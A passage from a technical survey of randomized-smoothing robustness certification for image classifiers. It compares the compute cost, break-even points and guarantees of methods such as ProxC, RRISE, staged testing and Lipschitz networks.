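Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC only where a bounded rate of mistakes is acceptable. Their examples are auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, processing large volumes of content, and deciding which requests to an online service need the full certificate. These uses involve many inputs, and in most of them no single mistake does much harm.

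The attacker must also not control which clean inputs arrive. Someone who supplies their own photographs can start from one that has no certificate but is likely to be approved, and the 5% limit does not apply then. The limit can also fail if the clean inputs change over time, in which case the developer can recalibrate by running the standard certificate on a few hundred recent images.

The false-approval rate also varies between calibration sets, as it does for RRISE. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25, with 500 calibration images, the rate on clean images averaged 1.58% and had a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points across calibration sets. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.26 points.

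*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) also gives up pointwise guarantees, but it certifies the classifier as a whole. It checks robustness on a sample of inputs and infers that, with high probability, inputs above a certain confidence have at least a certain radius. The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or classes. ProxC gives no such guarantee relating confidence to radius. Its threshold limits only how often approvals are false, so a confidence just above the threshold is weak evidence that a particular input is robust.

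## When the savings repay their cost

RRISE certifies an image in one forward pass, but its developer first has to run f on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many queries follow and how many passes each query would otherwise have taken. Each query might otherwise have taken far fewer than 100,000 passes, because several methods reduce the sampling without giving up the pointwise guarantee.

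### Dividing the offline cost by the saving

Suppose there are N training images, the developer samples each one n_t times, and training the surrogate costs as much as T forward passes. Standard certification takes n_q passes per query and the surrogate takes one. After m queries, the surrogate has cost N·n_t + T + m passes and sampling has cost m·n_q. The two are equal when

m = (N·n_t + T) / (n_q − 1).

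If the targets and the queries use the same number of copies, the number of copies cancels, and if T is also small, m is close to N. Park and colleagues use this formula and report break-even after 60,012 queries on FashionMNIST (60,000 training images), 50,010 on CIFAR-10 (50,000) and 100,022 on Tiny ImageNet (100,000). Any one-pass surrogate trained on votes would give nearly the same figures.

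ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so break-even would come after about 1.28 million queries. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, collecting 10,000 votes for each training image would take one graphics card more than five months. Some systems would soon break even, since a camera recording 30 frames per second produces a million images in just over nine hours. Someone auditing a fixed set of 10,000 images would never reach that point.

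### Against 500 samples instead of 10,000

The break-even point comes later when the alternative takes less computation. In Park and colleagues' tables, certified accuracy at radius 0 is almost the same with 500 copies as with 10,000 (34.83% and 34.75% on CIFAR-100, for example). As explained earlier, these figures probably include correctly labeled images that have no certificate. The true loss at radius 0 should still be small, because at the 25% failure level used in the comparison, about 52% of 500 votes is enough for a certificate.

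RRISE has no advantage at larger radii either. With σ = 0.25, 500 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.69 at that failure level, while RRISE cannot certify more than 0.51 on CIFAR-10.

Compared with sampling 500 copies per query, building targets with 10,000 copies reaches break-even after about a million queries on CIFAR-10 and two million on Tiny ImageNet. The developer could instead build the targets with 500 copies, which would lower the break-even point towards N. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 70.38% with 500-copy targets and 70.26% with 10,000-copy targets, so most of the offline sampling may be unnecessary.

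Counting forward passes also overstates the surrogate's speed advantage, because a graphics card processes many noisy copies in parallel. In the timings for Accelerated Smoothing, 1,000 copies took 129 milliseconds and the surrogate took 18, so it was only about seven times faster. Collecting the surrogate's training targets took about 185 hours. The surrogate saves 11.4 seconds per image compared with running 100,000 copies, so it recovers those hours after about 58,000 images. Compared with 1,000 copies, it saves 0.11 seconds per image and needs about six million images to recover them.

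### What training adds

Park and colleagues put the total offline computation on CIFAR-10 at 500,042,924 forward passes. Computing the targets takes 500 million of these, and training takes the other 42,924. They count each training update as three forward passes because the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass.

The remainder, 42,924, equals 3 × 98 × 146. An epoch, one run through the training images, has 98 batches of up to 512 images, and the surrogate performed best after 146 epochs on average. The same formula gives the training total on all four datasets. The calculation therefore appears to count a whole batch as one pass in training, although it counts the targets image by image. Counting training image by image too gives 3 × 50,000 × 146, or 21.9 million passes.

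When the targets take many passes to compute, the correction hardly matters. It moves the break-even point against 10,000 copies from 50,010 queries to about 52,200. If the targets and queries both use 500 copies, the targets take only 25 million passes, and the correction nearly doubles the break-even point, from about 50,000 queries to 94,000.

A developer can avoid most of this computation. RRISE's main version trains only the last layer on images that never change, so the output of the frozen layers could be computed once and stored. Training all the weights, starting from those of f, also took less time and reached its best version after about two epochs on CIFAR-10.

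The published total also leaves out calibration. Sampling 1,000 calibration images 10,000 times each takes another 10 million passes, which raises the break-even point by about 1,000 queries when the alternative is sampling 10,000 copies per query.

Students start saving computation overall much sooner because nobody has to collect votes for them. If a developer trains a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs to replace a ResNet-110 that needs six times as much arithmetic, training takes as much computation as about five million ResNet-110 passes. With 10,000 copies per query, the student saves the equivalent of about 8,300 ResNet-110 passes each time, so it makes up for its training after 600 queries. With 500 copies, it needs 12,000 queries.

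### Choosing the sample size for each input

The simplest alternative to a surrogate is to use fewer samples for every input. Seferis and colleagues derived an estimate of what this costs. For inputs with p_A of at least 0.8, the share of the true radius that n samples certify is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n,

with z = 3.09 as before. This gives 95% for 10,000 samples, 84% for 1,000 and 49% for 100. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they measured average radii of 0.501, 0.430 and 0.276 for these sample sizes, which is close to the predicted pattern.

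The formula treats a factor as constant when it actually grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, so it understates the loss for inputs with the highest p_A, such as the earlier example in which all samples agreed and the radius fell by 35%. Seferis and colleagues also suggest using their results to decide when to stop sampling. After a first batch, one would estimate how much a larger batch would add to the radius and continue only if the gain was large enough to justify more sampling.

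*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* introduced a way to set n separately for each input while limiting the loss of radius:

1. For each possible value of p_A, calculate the smallest n that keeps the radius within a chosen distance of the one the full budget would give. This table does not depend on the network or the images, and computing it takes less than a second.
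2. Run f on a pilot batch of 1% of the full budget and compute a two-sided confidence interval for p_A.
3. Look up the sample size over that interval and take the larger of the values at its two ends.
4. Run f until it has processed that many copies, and certify as usual.

The number of copies required varies widely between inputs. With a full budget of 100,000, σ = 0.5 and an allowed loss of 0.05, an input with a 90% vote needs a little over 2,000 copies, while one with a unanimous vote needs about 67,000.

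On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, certification with the full budget took 962 minutes. Allowing a loss of 0.10 reduced this to 185 minutes, with an average certified radius of 0.943. Dividing the same total number of samples equally among the images gave an average of 0.903, and at least one image lost 0.43 of its radius. At σ = 0.5, the speed-up was about 4.5-fold.

The loss falls more heavily on fragile inputs, because an image whose full radius is below 0.10 can lose its entire certificate without exceeding the limit. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was 40.2%, compared with 41.0% for the uniform cut. Limiting the loss to 5% of each image's radius avoids this problem but took 313 minutes.

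The published algorithm also has a small statistical flaw. It includes the pilot votes in the final bound even though they helped determine the sample size, so the failure level is not exactly α. Discarding the pilot votes would fix this but require up to 1,000 extra passes per image.

Stopping early makes the same problem worse. If a program computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stops when the result is good enough, each bound adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, so the program can stop after any sample and keep its guarantee. These bounds are somewhat looser than an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at the same sample size. Václav Voráček applied confidence sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024.

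Park and colleagues tested a method inspired by Voráček's work. It samples in up to ten steps and stops when a normal approximation predicts that more samples would add little to the radius. The final certificate uses an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, which does not account for the choice of when to stop. Dividing α equally among the ten possible stopping points would restore the guarantee. Even when every sample gets the same label, reaching the same radius would then take only a third more samples.

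They also tested an input-specific method, which they attribute to Seferis and colleagues, although its pilot batch and lookup table match the procedure above. On CIFAR-10, they report that RRISE breaks even with this method after about 211,000 queries and with early stopping after about 181,000. But the same table lists averages of 5,883 passes per image for the input-specific method and 7,281 for early stopping. With those averages, the break-even formula gives only 85,000 and 69,000 queries.

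The published break-even points instead match looser settings, which allow 5% slack rather than 1% and average 2,373 and 2,758 passes. These settings are a reasonable baseline, since certified accuracy at radius 0 barely changed. But the paper pairs the break-even points for these settings with the pass counts for the stricter ones.

### Testing one radius instead of measuring it

Many users only need to know whether an input is safe up to some fixed r. A certificate at r requires p_A to exceed Φ(r/σ), so the sampler has to establish which side of that threshold p_A lies on. The number of copies this takes is roughly proportional to

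p_A(1 − p_A) / (p_A − Φ(r/σ))².

Testing whether p_A exceeds a threshold takes few samples unless p_A is close to the threshold. Measuring the certified radius takes many samples even when p_A is far from the threshold, because the lower confidence bound has to be close to p_A.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a staged test. After a pilot batch picks the class, the first stage runs f on 100 fresh copies. If the lower bound on p_A is above the threshold, the procedure certifies the input. If an upper bound is below the threshold, it stops without certifying the input. Otherwise, it repeats the test on 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000 if needed.

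With four stages, each lower bound uses a failure level of α/4, so the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. Because this level is stricter, the last stage uses 120,000 copies so that it can certify radii as large as the standard procedure does with 100,000.

If r = σ = 0.25, the threshold is 84.1%. In the first stage, 96 votes out of 100 are enough, and an image with p_A = 0.99 gets at least 96 votes 99.7% of the time. Its true radius is 0.58, and measuring that radius to within 1% would take about 250,000 copies. Deciding an image with p_A = 0.85 may take 20,000 copies or more.

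At this r and σ on CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues obtained the following results for a noise-trained ResNet-110:

| Copies in the stage | Images decided in the stage | Average copies per test image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75.4% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 16.0% | 246 |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 860 |
| 120,000 | 3.0% | 3,600 |

The average was about 4,900 copies including the pilot batch, a twentyfold reduction with no loss in certified accuracy. The reduction was 34-fold with a base classifier trained to give consistent answers under noise. At r = 0.75 (3σ), the reductions were only five- to sixfold, because even unanimous votes cannot certify that radius in the first two stages.

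In the first example, the 3% of images that reach the last stage account for nearly three-quarters of the copies. Dropping that stage and abstaining on those images would reduce the average to about 1,300 copies per image. The certified ratio would fall by at most three percentage points, and the guarantee would remain pointwise.

ProxC's fallback mode has a similar structure, but its full certificate always takes 1,950 passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave early-stopping certificates to future work. A staged test could reduce the number of passes and might make the proxy unnecessary at small radii.

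Some of the saved passes can be used to run a better base classifier. Horváth and colleagues average the scores of ten networks. The networks' reactions to noise partly cancel, which raises p_A. They run the last five networks only when the first five disagree. At r = σ = 0.25, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.0% for a single network trained the same way. With staged testing, certifying an image took about as long as 15,000 passes of one network, far less than the 100,000 passes that standard certification of a single network uses.

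### Networks that certify in one pass

Networks with a built-in limit L on how fast their scores can change (a Lipschitz constant) need no sampling. Their certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. The limits of successive layers multiply, so designers can control L layer by layer. A layer that only rotates its input preserves distances, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, cannot increase them, so a network built entirely from such layers has L = 1.

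When the input moves by d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when the higher one falls and the lower one rises by the same amount, which changes the gap by √2 times the distance the list moves. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the radius is therefore 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. The proof has no failure probability, apart from possible rounding errors, and it holds for both clean and attacked inputs.

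At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, the best result that Zargarbashi and colleagues quote for such networks is the 41.2% mentioned earlier. It comes from a two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt, a 2026 design by Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson. A one-billion-parameter version reaches 40.3%, and the best of the quoted 2023 results is 35.0%. ProxC's certified accuracy at this radius is 48.5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues present it as more accurate than deterministic methods that need the same computation for certification, but they warn that the guarantees differ.

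The comparison is uneven, partly because a LipNeXt certificate is a proof about one image, whereas ProxC's guarantee is only marginal. This difference does not explain the whole gap on clean images. ProxC approved 2.3% of images that had no standard certificate, so at least 46.2% of images had a correct label, an approval and a standard certificate, though the user can't tell which approved images those are.

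The assumption that the two methods take equal computation is also doubtful, because it leaves out ProxC's label vote. On the other hand, LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 that ProxC used, so one LipNeXt pass may take far more computation.

Sampling with 100 passes is a better comparison because its guarantee is also pointwise, with a failure level of 0.001. Its estimated certified accuracy at this radius was about 49%. On these figures, a Lipschitz network makes most sense when there is no time to take a vote over noisy samples, or when the proof must be free of sampling error. Most of the offline work is training, since a developer cannot add the constraint to a finished network without changing it.

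### Costs that come back

A break-even calculation assumes that f, σ and the data stay the same. RRISE's targets record how one version of f votes at one noise level, so a new f or a new σ requires new targets. A team that updates its classifier every month must answer about N queries each month to break even, or about 20N if it builds targets with 10,000 copies when it could have sampled with 500. Park and colleagues suggest a surrogate that takes σ as an input, which could share some of the work between noise levels.

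When only the data change, RRISE may need only a new offset, which takes about 10 million passes to compute from 1,000 calibration images. But if q predicts the vote poorly on the new data, δ will grow and the developer may have to retrain q. Sampling, students and Lipschitz networks need no recalibration because their guarantees don't depend on where the inputs come from, though their accuracy may fall.

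ProxC takes much less computation to set up. Calibrating it on 500 images with a ResNet-50 takes about a million passes, and each later query saves 1,949, so it breaks even after about 510 queries. As with RRISE, the break-even point is close to the number of images sampled in advance. Compared with sampling that uses 100 passes, ProxC saves only 49 per query and breaks even after about 20,000 queries. ProxC-H, with up to 20,000 additional copies per calibration image, would break even after roughly 1,500 queries for the vision transformer that otherwise needs 10,000 passes.

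Using a vote to choose the label limits how much computation any surrogate can save. If each RRISE query also ran f 100 times, it would return g's label, and the break-even point against sampling 10,000 copies would barely change. Against 500 copies, the break-even point would rise from 1.0 million queries to 1.25 million. If 100 copies are enough for the certificate as well, the surrogate never breaks even.

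Fallback calls reduce the saving in a similar way. On ordinary images, ProxC with fallback saves an average of 1,171 passes per query at r = 0.14, and it takes about 850 queries to save as many passes as calibration used. At r = 0.5, it saves an average of 488 passes per query and takes about 2,050 queries. A rejected image takes slightly longer than it would with standard sampling, so fallback does not help a system with a strict time limit. Someone who deliberately sends images that the proxy rejects can eliminate the saving.

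### The methods side by side

The results below come from different networks, datasets and failure levels, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | Passes per query | Offline cost beyond training f | Guarantee | Radius or accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard sampling | 2,000 to 100,000 | None | Pointwise, for g | Up to 3.81σ with 100,000 copies |
| Uniform cut to 1,000 copies | 1,000 | None | Pointwise, for g | About 84% of the radius; at most 2.46σ |
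| Input-specific sampling | About 19,000 to 33,000 on ImageNet | A lookup table | Pointwise if the pilot votes are discarded | Within 0.05 or 0.10 of the full radius |
| Staged test | About 3,000 to 5,000 at r = σ; 17,000 to 19,000 at 3σ | None | Pointwise, at one r | No measured loss at r |
| Student | Same number, but faster | Training the student | Pointwise, for the student's smoothed classifier | 95% of the average radius on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet in two examples |
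| Incremental Randomized Smoothing | 100 to 1,000 of the student in most tests | Full sampling of f on the same inputs | Pointwise, for the student's smoothed classifier | Never more than the stored radius |
| Gaussian-averaged network | 1 | Retraining in steps | None unless the averages are exact | At most 1.25σ |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 100 of f, 1 of the surrogate | 100,000 copies per training image | None for the radius | Average 6 to 11% smaller, but about a fifth of radii too large |
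| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 1, plus derivatives | Estimating the curvature of the loss | None | Most radii for clean-trained networks are above the ceiling |
| RRISE | 1 | 10,000 copies per training image, plus calibration | Marginal, for g but not for q near x | On CIFAR-10, at most 2.05σ at a 25% failure level and 0.25σ at 1% |
| ProxC | 51 | About 2,000 copies per calibration image | Marginal, at one r; the proof needs the any-class rule | 87% of certified accuracy at r = 0.14 and 59% at r = 0.5 |
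| ProxC with fallback | 829 to 1,512 | Same as ProxC | Same as ProxC | All standard certificates, plus false approvals |
| ProxC-H | 51 | Up to 20,000 more copies per calibration image | Same as ProxC | 82% of certified accuracy at r = 0.5 with the vision transformer |
| ProxC-A | 1 | 2 passes per calibration image | Marginal, for a random label | 25.2% certified accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25 |
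| Lipschitz network | 1 | Training a constrained network | Pointwise, without sampling error | 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 0.14, against 56.1% for sampling |
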